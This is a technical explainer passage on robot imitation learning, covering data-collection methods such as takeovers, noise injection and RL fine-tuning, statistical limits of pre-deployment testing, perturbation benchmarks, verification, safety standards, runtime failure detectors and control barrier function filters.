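On a real two-armed robot, RaC hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data. Hu and colleagues compare this with ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier system that succeeded in 75% of trials after training on about 89 hours of demonstrations. The difference in success rate could easily be due to chance, but RaC used about an eighteenth of the data. The two systems ran on different robots, so the comparison with ordinary demonstrations on Hu and colleagues' own robot is more reliable. In that comparison, RaC needed at most half as much data for the same result. It also outperformed HG-DAgger on all three real tasks.

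These figures leave out some of the human effort. Hu and colleagues did not count runs that the policy completed alone toward their data budget, but someone presumably had to watch those runs in case they needed to take over.

They also found that success rates rose roughly in line with the average number of recoveries in successful rollouts. This fits the idea that retrying helps, but policies from later rounds had more training data of every kind, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of recoveries.

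In one simulated rollout of a policy trained only on full demonstrations, the arms kept pressing with excessive force until a part went in. The rollout counted as a success, but on a real assembly line the same behaviour could break the part or injure someone holding it.

### Adding noise to the expert's commands

With noise injection, the expert controls the robot, but software adds a random amount to each command before the motors carry it out. The robot drifts off course, and the expert's next commands show how to bring it back.

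DART (Laskey and colleagues, 2017) alternates between training a policy and collecting data so that it can adjust the noise to resemble the policy's errors. On a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by 5% during collection, while DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the expert. DART therefore produces similar training data with much less bad behaviour by the robot.

Zhang and colleagues study a simpler method that collects all its data before training. In half of the runs, the expert acts undisturbed. In the other half, the robot executes

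$$u_t + \sigma z_t, \qquad u_t=\pi_E(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $z_t$ is random noise with a length of at most 1, and σ sets its strength. The recording contains $u_t$, the expert's intended action, without the noise. Behaviour cloning then uses both halves.

Their theorem measures execution error as the squared distance between the policy's run and the expert's run from the same start, capped at 1 for each step and added up over the task. The theorem's bound has the form

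$$\text{execution error}\;\le\; C\,\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\times\text{error on the mixed recordings}$$

Here C depends on the system but not on H. The error can therefore grow in proportion to the length of the task, whereas without noisy recordings it can grow exponentially in some unstable systems. The theorem requires that small disturbances die out while the expert is in control, that the system and policies respond smoothly, and that σ stays below a limit set by that smoothness.

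### Why the noise reaches the right situations

The method works because noise and policy mistakes reach the robot in the same way, through its motors. Noise in a car's steering moves it sideways, as steering mistakes do, and neither can lift the car off the road. For small disturbances, the distance $\delta_t$ from the undisturbed path approximately follows

$$\delta_{t+1}=(A_t+B_tK_t)\,\delta_t+B_te_t$$

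where $A_t$ describes how a displacement carries over to the next step, $B_t$ how actions move the system, $K_t$ how the expert responds to the displacement, and $e_t$ is the error or noise in the action. If the noise is equally strong in every action direction, the resulting spread of states is proportional to $\sigma^2 W_t$, with

$$W_t=\sum_{s<t}\Phi_{s,t}\,B_sB_s^{\top}\,\Phi_{s,t}^{\top}$$

Here $\Phi_{s,t}$ maps a displacement just after step s to the resulting displacement at step t. In directions where $W_t$ is large, small action errors produce large displacements. The noise also pushes the robot furthest in these directions, so the recordings show the clearest corrections there. The recordings contain little information about directions where $W_t$ is small, but action errors also have little effect in them.

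Suppose the state is a single number that follows $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$, so an uncorrected error doubles at every step. The expert always takes the action $u_t=-2x_t$. Undisturbed runs from $x=0$ contain only the action 0. If noise pushes $x$ to 0.1, the run also contains the action −0.2, which shows how strongly the policy has to correct.

The undisturbed runs are necessary because noise can shift the average path. If a system's response is curved, equal pushes to the left and right do not cancel exactly. The shift is proportional to σ², so its square is proportional to σ⁴. Zhang and colleagues prove that training only on noisy runs can leave an execution error of order σ⁴, even if the recorded actions are noise-free. Including undisturbed runs lets an engineer use stronger noise without this added error.

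### Tests of noise injection and its limits

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, by cloning the behavior of trained networks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, strong enough noise gave results similar to DAgger's and DART's, even though the method never ran the learned policy while collecting data. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than plain noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor rollouts during DAgger's data collection and to DART's aggressive shaping of the noise.

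Recording the intended action was essential. At σ = 1, the noise changed each of HalfCheetah's six commands by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on the intended commands improved performance, while training on the noisy ones severely reduced it. The exact share of undisturbed runs mattered little once there were enough noisy ones.

The experts in these tests were networks that respond instantly and consistently. A person reacts late to a jolt and may overcorrect, and the recording then includes the overcorrection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for very dexterous robots. A random push of this size could also be dangerous when a real arm is holding a knife. Weaker noise reduces that danger, but the policy then has to fit the recordings more accurately because of the $1/\sigma^2$ in the bound.

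The theorem covers small disturbances around the expert's path, so it does not apply to a knocked-over cup. Contact can also violate the smoothness condition. Moving a gripper one millimetre further may tip over a bottle it would otherwise not have touched, and the expert would respond completely differently in the two situations.

### Altering recorded driving data

Software can also simulate a car being off course, as ALVINN's shifted images did. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) applied this idea in *ChauffeurNet* at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. They found that plain behaviour cloning could not handle complex situations even with 30 million examples, or about 60 days of driving.

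ChauffeurNet's input is a top-down drawing of the road and nearby vehicles, produced by other software. Moving the car in such a drawing is much easier than producing a realistic camera image from a new position. The researchers moved the car off its recorded path and fitted a smooth path back. Some of the altered paths hit another vehicle or left the road, so the training loss included penalties for both, which supply information that demonstrations of good driving lack.

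This kind of collection is cheap and physically harmless, but the quality of its labels depends on the calculation that produces them. A smooth path back to the lane is usually correct on an empty road. In traffic, another driver might have braked or swerved in response to the displaced car, but the recording shows only how that driver reacted to the car's original position. The calculated path could then teach the policy to return to a gap that would no longer exist.

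### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Reinforcement learning needs no label for the correct action, so a policy can learn a recovery that nobody demonstrated. Imitation first gives the policy a reasonable starting point, since random motions would rarely complete a task. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo researchers combined the two methods, training a driving policy on over 100,000 miles of human driving and adding simple rewards for avoiding failures in simulation. On the most difficult test scenarios, this policy had over 38% fewer failures than one trained by imitation alone. Imitation alone already did well in easy scenarios that the recordings covered.

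*π*0.6* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. Its method, RECAP, uses demonstrations, the policy's own runs and human takeovers. A second network, the value function, predicts how the rest of a run will go. The reward subtracts one point for each step before success and a large penalty for a failed run. RECAP then estimates each action's advantage A, which is how much better the run went than the value function predicted.

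The policy learns from good and bad actions, but training marks which is which. A label I is 1 if the advantage exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and actions from human takeovers always receive a 1. With g the written instruction, the loss is

$$L=-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,g)\;-\;\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid I,o,g)$$

The first term is ordinary imitation, and α sets the weight of the second. When the policy runs on the robot, it receives I = 1, so it produces the kind of action that led to better results. Engineers can then use the improved policy to collect more runs. *ExToken* (2026), a later paper on exploration in reinforcement fine-tuning, classifies RECAP as offline reinforcement learning because the method trains on stored runs.

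Failed runs are useful here because the label separates good actions from bad ones. Behaviour cloning had no such label in Mandlekar and colleagues' experiment with the can, so it copied the throws that missed the bin.

Physical Intelligence tested the policy on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Reducing failures tenfold would take more than three such halvings, and further rounds may not help as much.

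The choice of reward also affects safety. A reward for finishing quickly favours fast movements, even near someone's hand, unless the engineer adds a penalty for them. Physical Intelligence's researchers report a related problem with an earlier method that amplified the advantage label's influence while the robot was operating. Strong amplification could push actions to extremes and make the robot move aggressively, so they adjusted the threshold during training instead.

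### Hazards that collection does not reach

DAgger, takeovers and reinforcement learning collect data on the situations that a policy's own actions lead to. They are much less effective at capturing events the policy doesn't cause, such as a child running into the road, and adding noise to the steering does not make such events more likely. If a child runs into the road in one of every 10,000 drives, as assumed earlier, engineers need about 30,000 drives for a 95% chance of recording it at least once.

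When engineers stage a hazard, for example by pushing a dummy into the road, the policy may learn to brake for dummies rather than for people. Engineers can also stage only the hazards they have thought of. Altered recordings and rewards have the same limit, because a person has to decide which objects the software moves and which outcomes the reward penalises.

The world can also change after collection. The guarantees for DAgger and noise injection cover how the policy performs relative to the expert in the environment where the data was collected. In the earlier recycling-bin experiment, for example, a policy that had learned to recover and retry on the original bin might keep sliding the reweighted one. Engineers could run DAgger with the reweighted bin, but the method keeps all earlier data, including the labels for sliding. The cameras cannot distinguish the two bins, so the old and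 new labels would contradict each other until someone removed the old ones.

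## What tests before deployment can show

If a policy succeeds in 37 of 40 test runs, its measured success rate is 92.5%. Its rate over thousands of later runs could be quite different, because 40 runs are a small sample. Statistical methods can bound the likely difference, but only if the later runs resemble the tests.

### The range behind a success rate

The standard tool is the exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k successes in n runs, the ends of the 95% interval, $p_L$ and $p_U$, satisfy

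$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$. If the true rate were $p_L$, a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. If it were $p_U$, a result at least as bad would be equally rare. For 37 successes in 40 runs, the interval is 79.6% to 98.4%, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 20.4%, a thirteenfold range.

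Cowling's ACT policies had this score after training on 100 demonstrations. The 40 runs came from four separately trained models, each tested on the same ten arrangements of the balls. The runs were therefore not 40 independent samples of the possible arrangements, and the interval may understate the uncertainty about new ones.

Safety usually depends on much rarer events. If n independent runs contain no harmful failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability p solves

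$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, forty runs without harm are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a harm rate as high as about 7% per run. For a robot that works continuously and fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failure in T hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so the 95% upper limit on λ after T hours without failure is about 3/T. Showing that harmful failures occur less than once per 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours without one, or 3.4 years of running a single robot day and night. Cowling's rollouts together lasted at most about 11 hours.

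A safe robot can also fail such a test. A robot with a true rate of one harmful failure per 100,000 hours, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 hours. If one occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 hours in total to support the same claim, and should plan for that possibility from the start.

A hundred robots could complete the 30,000 hours in under two weeks. But if they all work in one warehouse in June, they share the same lamps and floor, and none of them is tested in winter light. After retraining, engineers can count the hours recorded with the old policy towards the new one only if they have a reason to think the two behave alike.

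### Trials from the conditions of use

These calculations assume that every trial is an independent draw from the conditions in which people will use the robot. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, recommend writing down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions before testing begins. They give two examples of practices that break the assumption: continuing until enough runs have succeeded, and testing while the light changes at sunset.

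A policy's success rate can depend heavily on which other objects are in view. Researchers trained a policy to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. When they added objects that were not red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 runs. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and most of the failures happened because it did not grasp the cup. The 95% lower confidence limits on the success rate were 64.1% and 3.5%, and each applies only to the setting tested.

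People are poor at predicting which changes will matter. When Vincent and colleagues changed only colours in simulation, a policy that lifted a cube was hardly affected by a blue cube, but policies for placing a can and fitting a square nut did much worse. The researchers could not explain the difference. A tester who chose conditions by intuition might have left out the harmful ones, and perfect runs in the other conditions would not have revealed them.

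### Getting more from few trials

Success counts are whole numbers, which makes the exact interval slightly wider than necessary. Vincent and colleagues correct this by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count before they calculate the lower limit. The limit then has exactly the chosen confidence, and on average no other valid limit lies closer to the true rate. Because the added number is random, two laboratories with identical results can report slightly different limits. Across five simulated tasks with 40 runs per calculation, the limits held in 90% to 97% of repetitions, close to the intended 95%.

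They also bound the whole distribution of a continuous score, such as the largest force a gripper applies. A simple version, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound, adds the same margin to the observed share of runs below every possible score:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With 40 runs and 95% confidence (α = 0.05), the margin of error ε is 0.19. The tester can then examine any threshold after seeing the data, but up to 19% of future runs could be worse than the worst run in the test. A tighter version of the bound improves this slightly. For a single threshold chosen in advance, the rule of three gives a limit of about 7%.

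Conventional statistical tests for comparing two policies assume that the number of runs is fixed beforehand. If the result is unclear and the tester adds runs and tests again, each new test is another chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced tests, the risk of declaring a difference between equally good policies grows from 5% to about 14%.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a procedure called STEP that lets the tester check the results after every pair of runs. The tester chooses only a maximum number of runs. A computer works out in advance which pairs of success counts justify stopping, so that the total risk of a false positive stays below the chosen level. STEP needed up to 32% fewer runs than earlier sequential methods.

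Snyder and colleagues compared two versions of a towel-folding policy on a real robot. One succeeded in 56% of 50 runs and the other in 92%. STEP, a statistical test, would have detected the difference after 19 runs of each. In another comparison, a policy for placing a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% of runs when distracting objects were rare and 59% when they were more common. After 100 runs in each condition, the test had still not detected a difference. If those percentages were the true rates, confirming the difference would take about 500 runs in each condition. An inconclusive test is therefore weak evidence that a change in conditions did no harm.

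STEP handles only pass-or-fail results. Toyota Research Institute's *Trustworthy Learning under Uncertainty (TLU)* page lists two follow-ups from 2026. *Beyond Binary Success* is about comparisons with richer scores, and *AnyRank* is about ranking several policies.

Widening the range of conditions can also improve tests. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven institutions compare policies on the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator arranged a scene, chose a task and ran two policies from nearly identical starts without knowing which was which. The evaluators made 612 comparisons. To obtain a reference ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 runs in total. The pairwise comparisons reproduced this ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

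However, a ranking is not a failure rate. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, the probability that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

where θ is a policy's strength. A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. Adding 10 to every strength changes none of the probabilities, so the best policy in the ranking could still be dangerous. Atreya and colleagues also found that evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred the one that moved more swiftly or confidently, which is not necessarily the safer one. A trained person with a hand ready to intervene screens new policies before they enter the pool, which protects the robots but also means that the published comparisons leave out the policies most likely to damage them.

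### Changing the camera, the objects and the instruction

Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes it hard to vary one condition at a time. Perturbation benchmarks vary conditions individually in simulation, and several build on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks from earlier sections. The standard LIBERO test uses the same tasks, objects and scenes as training, with only slight changes to the objects' starting positions.

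*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes seven factors to make 10,030 variants of the tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the ten policies in the paper's first analysis. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster version of OpenVLA, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs compressed action tokens.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
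| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

The standard test would rank π0 above π0-FAST, but π0-FAST did far better when the camera moved. Some of the changes were large, with the camera up to twice as far away or swung round by as much as 75 degrees. A sharp drop in performance is therefore less surprising than Fei and colleagues suggest by calling the changes modest.

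A high score after a change can also be misleading. Rewording the instruction barely lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate, but removing it also had little effect on one set of tasks. When Fei and colleagues named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object. The policy handled rewording well because it was ignoring the instruction, so an engineer could not rely on it to follow an instruction to leave something alone.

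Changes also interact. Suppose a policy succeeds in 97% of unchanged runs, 60% with the camera moved and 77% with the objects moved. If the two changes had independent effects, combining them would leave

$$0.97\times\frac{0.60}{0.97}\times\frac{0.77}{0.97}\approx 0.48$$

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with 2,000 trials per condition and found that pairs of changes generally reduced performance more than the effects of each change alone would predict. Testing each factor separately can therefore overestimate performance when several change at once.

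*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports even larger drops. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 succeeded in over 90% of standard runs but almost never when objects were moved further or the task changed. The best exception was π0.5, with a 38% success rate on one set of tasks with moved objects. In some runs where the target object was missing, the arm still reached for the object's usual place and closed the gripper. When the instruction was replaced with random letters, the robot still carried out the original task. Layout changes had a much milder effect in LIBERO-Plus, perhaps partly because it mixed moved targets with added distractors, which several policies handled well.

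More recent policies do better. The best overall score on LIBERO-Plus in 2025, without training on varied scenes, was 69.6%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own policy and 85.7% for π0.5. Its policy scored 96.2% with new starting poses but 60.9% with camera changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another policy's score fell from 96.75% on the standard tasks to 80.03% on the variants. *ΔWAM*'s policy still failed about seven times as often on the variants as on the standard tasks, and the policy in *RoboSeed* about six times as often.

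*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) also disturbs the robot's joint readings and its actions. Two of its seven policies both succeeded 95% of the time under normal conditions, but their overall success rates under disturbances differed by 7.7 percentage points. Two policies almost always failed when given misleading extra instructions, while motion blur was especially harmful to another. A single overall robustness score would hide these differences.

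Training data can be extended to cover the changes a test makes. When Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. The first improvement helps anyone whose camera may move, but the camera tests no longer show how the policy handles conditions missing from its demonstrations.

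Researchers chose how often each change occurs in these tests, so the percentages don't measure how often a policy would fail in real use. In RoboSeed, the success rate was 94.9% with changed lighting and 60.8% with a changed starting pose. The same policy would therefore perform very differently in a factory where the arm always starts from the same pose than in a home where people push it aside. The scoring can also hide danger. LIBERO-PRO counts a run as a success if the robot meets the goal at any point before the limit, even if it knocked over a glass on the way.

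### What simulation can replace

In simulation, engineers can easily run thousands of variants, repeat a run exactly and let a robot crash without damaging hardware, so it is well suited to finding failures. If a simulated arm reaches for an object that is no longer there, they have a specific case to try on the real robot. Simulation can also help screen policies before real tests, although Atreya and colleagues note that simulated results sometimes fail to reflect real performance.

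A long run of simulated successes is weaker evidence. Let $F_{\text{sim}}$ and $F_{\text{real}}$ be the failure rates in simulation and reality. Then

$$F_{\text{real}}\;\le\; F_{\text{sim}}+\lvert F_{\text{real}}-F_{\text{sim}}\rvert$$

More simulated runs measure the failure rate in simulation more precisely, but they don't measure how far it differs from the real rate. If the two rates might differ by one percentage point, no amount of simulation can establish a real failure rate of one in 10,000. Engineers need real runs to measure the difference, and measuring it that precisely takes about as many as they hoped to avoid. Simulated cloth, friction and people are all approximations, and a simulator produces only the kinds of events that its programmers put in.

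### Formal verification

A proof could cover every input in a defined set, including those that no tester tries. Take the unstable system from the previous section, $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$, where an uncorrected error doubles at each step. Suppose a verification program proves that the policy's action u satisfies

$$\lvert 2x+u\rvert\le 0.1\quad\text{for every } x \text{ between } -0.1 \text{ and } 0.1$$

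If the system starts in this range, it stays there at every later step. Engineers call such a range an invariant set. The guarantee is not probabilistic and has no time limit, but it depends on the equation being right.

Verification of this kind has worked for small networks with a few meaningful inputs. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used their program Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 internal units. The program could prove, for example, that a network would never report the situation as clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

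The first obstacle to verifying a camera-based policy is specifying its possible inputs. An engineer can describe an approaching aircraft by ranges of distance, angle and speed, but nobody has a comparable mathematical description of every image in which a hand is near a mug. The π0.5 policy in Cowling's study received two images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 300,000 numbers, and most combinations of these numbers do not form a picture of anything. A verifier could let every pixel in one recorded image vary slightly, which would cover some camera noise but not a hand that moves ten centimetres.

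The second obstacle to a proof is the network's size. Each unit in the aircraft networks is either on or off, so 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids checking most of them, but the computation can still grow exponentially with the number of units. π0.5 has billions of weights, and a proof would also have to cover the random noise from which it generates each chunk.

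A proof about the robot's behaviour needs a model of what happens after each action. Vincent and colleagues note that formal methods usually require a simple policy and an environment whose uncertainty stays within known limits. Pushing a half-full bottle across a wet table with a gripper does not meet these conditions.

*Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022) partly solves the input problem for an aircraft taxiing on a runway. The researchers trained a second network to turn the aircraft's position and a few extra numbers into a plausible camera image, then connected it to the controller. The combined network had only a few inputs, so existing tools could prove that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway. The proof holds only for images that the second network can produce, so it would not cover fog if that network had been trained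 only on images from clear days.

### Standards and safety cases

Neither tests nor proofs can cover everything a learned policy might do, so safety rules for machines rely heavily on other protections. ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. It requires a risk assessment and reliable safety functions, such as emergency stops and limits on speed or force near people. These requirements apply whether a programmer or a neural network determines the robot's movements, so a robot whose policy has a 99% success rate still needs a protective stop.

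The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Control systems with such behaviour must also keep a machine within its defined task and movement space. It is less clear how this wording applies to a policy whose weights stay fixed after training. A manufacturer may avoid the question by using the policy to move a robot arm and conventional equipment to perform the safety functions.

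Developers of automated driving systems often assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, takes this approach. The developer first defines the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which the vehicle may drive itself. Each claim about a hazard, such as a child running into the road, then needs its own evidence.

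In a safety case, a developer with 30,000 failure-free hours must also argue that those hours represent the whole operational design domain and that the hazard occurred often enough for the result to be informative, because the success rate alone shows neither. A safety case cannot make up for missing evidence, and an assessor may overlook a hazard that the developer never considered.

### Failures in the field

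Public records contain few field failures that investigators have traced to imitation training. However, an accident involving a system built by other methods shows how an unanticipated situation can contribute to a death. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that the driving software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

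The record of one accident rarely contains enough information for investigators to show that a gap or pattern in the demonstrations caused a cloned policy's behaviour. Laboratories, however, can change the training data and test again. Cowling did this by removing the idle frames that had kept Diffusion Policy from moving. Cowling also notes that OpenVLA's developers reported the same kind of failure in 2024, when their robot froze during tests until they removed near-zero actions from the training data. An outside investigator could repeat such an experiment only with access to the manufacturer's demonstrations and training software.

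## Monitoring and restricting a policy while it runs

No set of tests includes every situation a robot will meet, so engineers can run other software alongside the policy. A failure detector raises an alarm when a run seems to be going wrong. A safety filter changes individual commands before they reach the motors. Other systems ask a person what to do. These approaches offer widely different guarantees, several of which are about something other than harm.

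### Setting an alarm threshold

Most failure detectors compute a score at every step and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using successful runs. Suppose an engineer records 99 successful runs and notes the highest score in each. To limit false alarms to 5%, the engineer sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these scores.

If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It passes the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. In general, with n successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

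$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The method works for any score, whatever its distribution. At the 5% level it needs at least 19 calibration runs, because with fewer, k is larger than n. The 5% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so with one particular set of 99 runs, the actual rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

This calibration does not limit missed failures. A detector that gave every run a random score would also have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would catch only 5% of failures. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs fail and the detector catches nine of them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the 990 successful runs produce about 50 alarms, so roughly 85% of alarms are false.

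### Why unfamiliar observations are a poor warning

One way to score a run is to measure how much the current image differs from images in earlier runs. A network turns each image into a vector, and the score is the distance between the current vector and the earlier ones. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) tested three such scores on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of other sizes. With the other sizes, all three scores triggered an alarm in every run, whether it failed or succeeded.

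Unfamiliar observations therefore did not mean that the policy would fail. This kind of score worked well in another task, pushing a T-shaped block, because unfamiliar observations happened to accompany failure there.

Another way to detect unsafe actions is to train several copies of a policy and measure how much their actions disagree. Ahmed and Begum (2026) tried this in *TAIL-Safe* with five copies on a candy-picking task. An unsafe step had a higher disagreement score than a safe one only 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. This is a risk whenever all the copies learn from the same demonstrations, since they share any gaps in coverage.

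### Sentinel and disagreement between chunks

Agia and colleagues' monitor, Sentinel, compares a policy's successive predictions. A policy that predicts h actions and executes the first k before predicting again makes two predictions for each of the remaining h − k moments. Conflicting predictions can lead to a collision, as in the earlier bottle example.

Random sampling can also make two individual chunks differ, so Sentinel samples a batch of chunks each time and compares the two distributions. With $p_t$ the earlier distribution over the shared moments, $q_{t+k}$ the later one and D a distance between them, the score after j new chunks is

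$$\eta=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\big(p_{ik},\,q_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

Adding up the distances lets the detector catch slight but persistent jitter. In the box task with other sizes, the summed score caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 7% of successful runs.

The method needs overlapping predictions. Diffusion Policy had 24 overlapping actions per chunk in Cowling's study, but ACT, SmolVLA and π0.5 executed their whole chunks, so there would have been nothing to compare. The score also misses failures where the policy is consistently wrong. On tests where most failures were of this kind, it caught 44% of failures. It might also have missed the arm in Cowling's study that never left its rest position, and it might miss a policy that steadily keeps pouring while a hand reaches for the mug.

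To catch consistent failures, Sentinel also sends a vision-language model video of the run, the time limit and a description of the task, and prompts it to assess whether the robot is making progress. Adding this check raised detection on those tests from 44% to 93% and false alarms by 7 percentage points. The model took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which is fast enough to notice a stalled robot but far too slow to prevent a collision.

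On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. Ten out of ten is consistent with a true detection rate of about 70%. Agia and colleagues calibrated the chunk score on only 10 successful runs, so conformal calibration cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or 9%. They state that Sentinel has no formal guarantee of detecting failures and detects them as they occur rather than in advance.

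### FAIL-Detect and SAFE

FAIL-Detect also learns from successful runs alone. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared several scores for it in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, and the best overall uses a flow network that turns observations into noise. The network maps a familiar observation to a vector Z that looks like a sample from a standard bell curve. Z tends to be longer when the observation is unfamiliar, so the score is its squared length, $\lVert Z\rVert^2$.

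The threshold changes during the run. With $\mu_t$ the average score of successful runs at time t and $w_t$ a margin set by conformal calibration, the alarm sounds when

$$\lVert Z_t\rVert^2 > \mu_t+w_t$$

A constant threshold would have to be high enough for the moment when successful runs normally score highest, such as a difficult grasp, so it could miss smaller irregularities at other times. The margin is wide enough that a new successful run from the same conditions has a probability of at least 1 − α of staying below the threshold throughout.

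Xu and colleagues tested detectors on four simulated tasks, with 2,000 rollouts per test, and on two real tasks with a two-armed robot, with 50 rollouts each. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The best detector in each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, a detector that caught 57% of failures and raised false alarms in 5% of successes would score 76%. These averages are somewhat optimistic because an engineer has to choose a detector before knowing which will do best.

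On the same graphics card, FAIL-Detect's flow score took about 0.04 seconds per step, while Sentinel's chunk comparison, with 256 sampled chunks, took 1.45 seconds.

The false-alarm guarantee did not hold in some changed scenes. When the real robot was given a crumpled towel, or a green one instead of white or grey, most of the detectors flagged many successful runs, sometimes nearly all, if they used thresholds from the original scene. Xu and colleagues suggest that these successes were often slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Recalibrating in each new scene helped, but it requires successful runs there, so an engineer cannot do it for a change nobody expected.

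*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models that reads the policy's internal features instead of the raw observations. A small network turns these features into a failure score, which works across tasks because the features reflect success and failure in similar ways. The engineer calibrates the threshold on tasks the detector has seen, then uses it on new ones. The detector may still work well on a new task, but the 5% guarantee no longer applies, because successful runs may have a different range of scores. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on this method to detect failures when conditions change after training. Like *SAFE*, it sets its threshold from successful runs, so its calibration limits only false alarms.

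### How a safety filter changes an action

A detector leaves open what the robot should do after an alarm. A safety filter directly changes commands that would lead to a forbidden state. The standard version uses a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe ones. It also uses a model of how the state x responds to a command u:

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u$$

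The filter allows only commands that keep h from falling too quickly near the boundary:

$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here α is a positive constant that sets how early the filter intervenes. At h = 0, the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall any further. If the policy's command $u_\pi$ breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command $u$ that satisfies the condition, the one with the smallest $\lVert u-u_\pi\rVert^2$.

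For example, suppose a gripper must stay at least 10 centimetres from a person's hand. With d the distance in metres, h = d − 0.1. If the hand is still and the gripper moves towards it at speed u, then h falls at rate u, so the condition becomes

$$u\le\alpha\,(d-0.1)$$

With α = 2 per second and a distance of 30 centimetres, the limit is 0.4 metres a second. If the policy commands 0.5, the filter reduces it to 0.4. At 15 centimetres the limit is 0.1, and at 10 centimetres it is zero.

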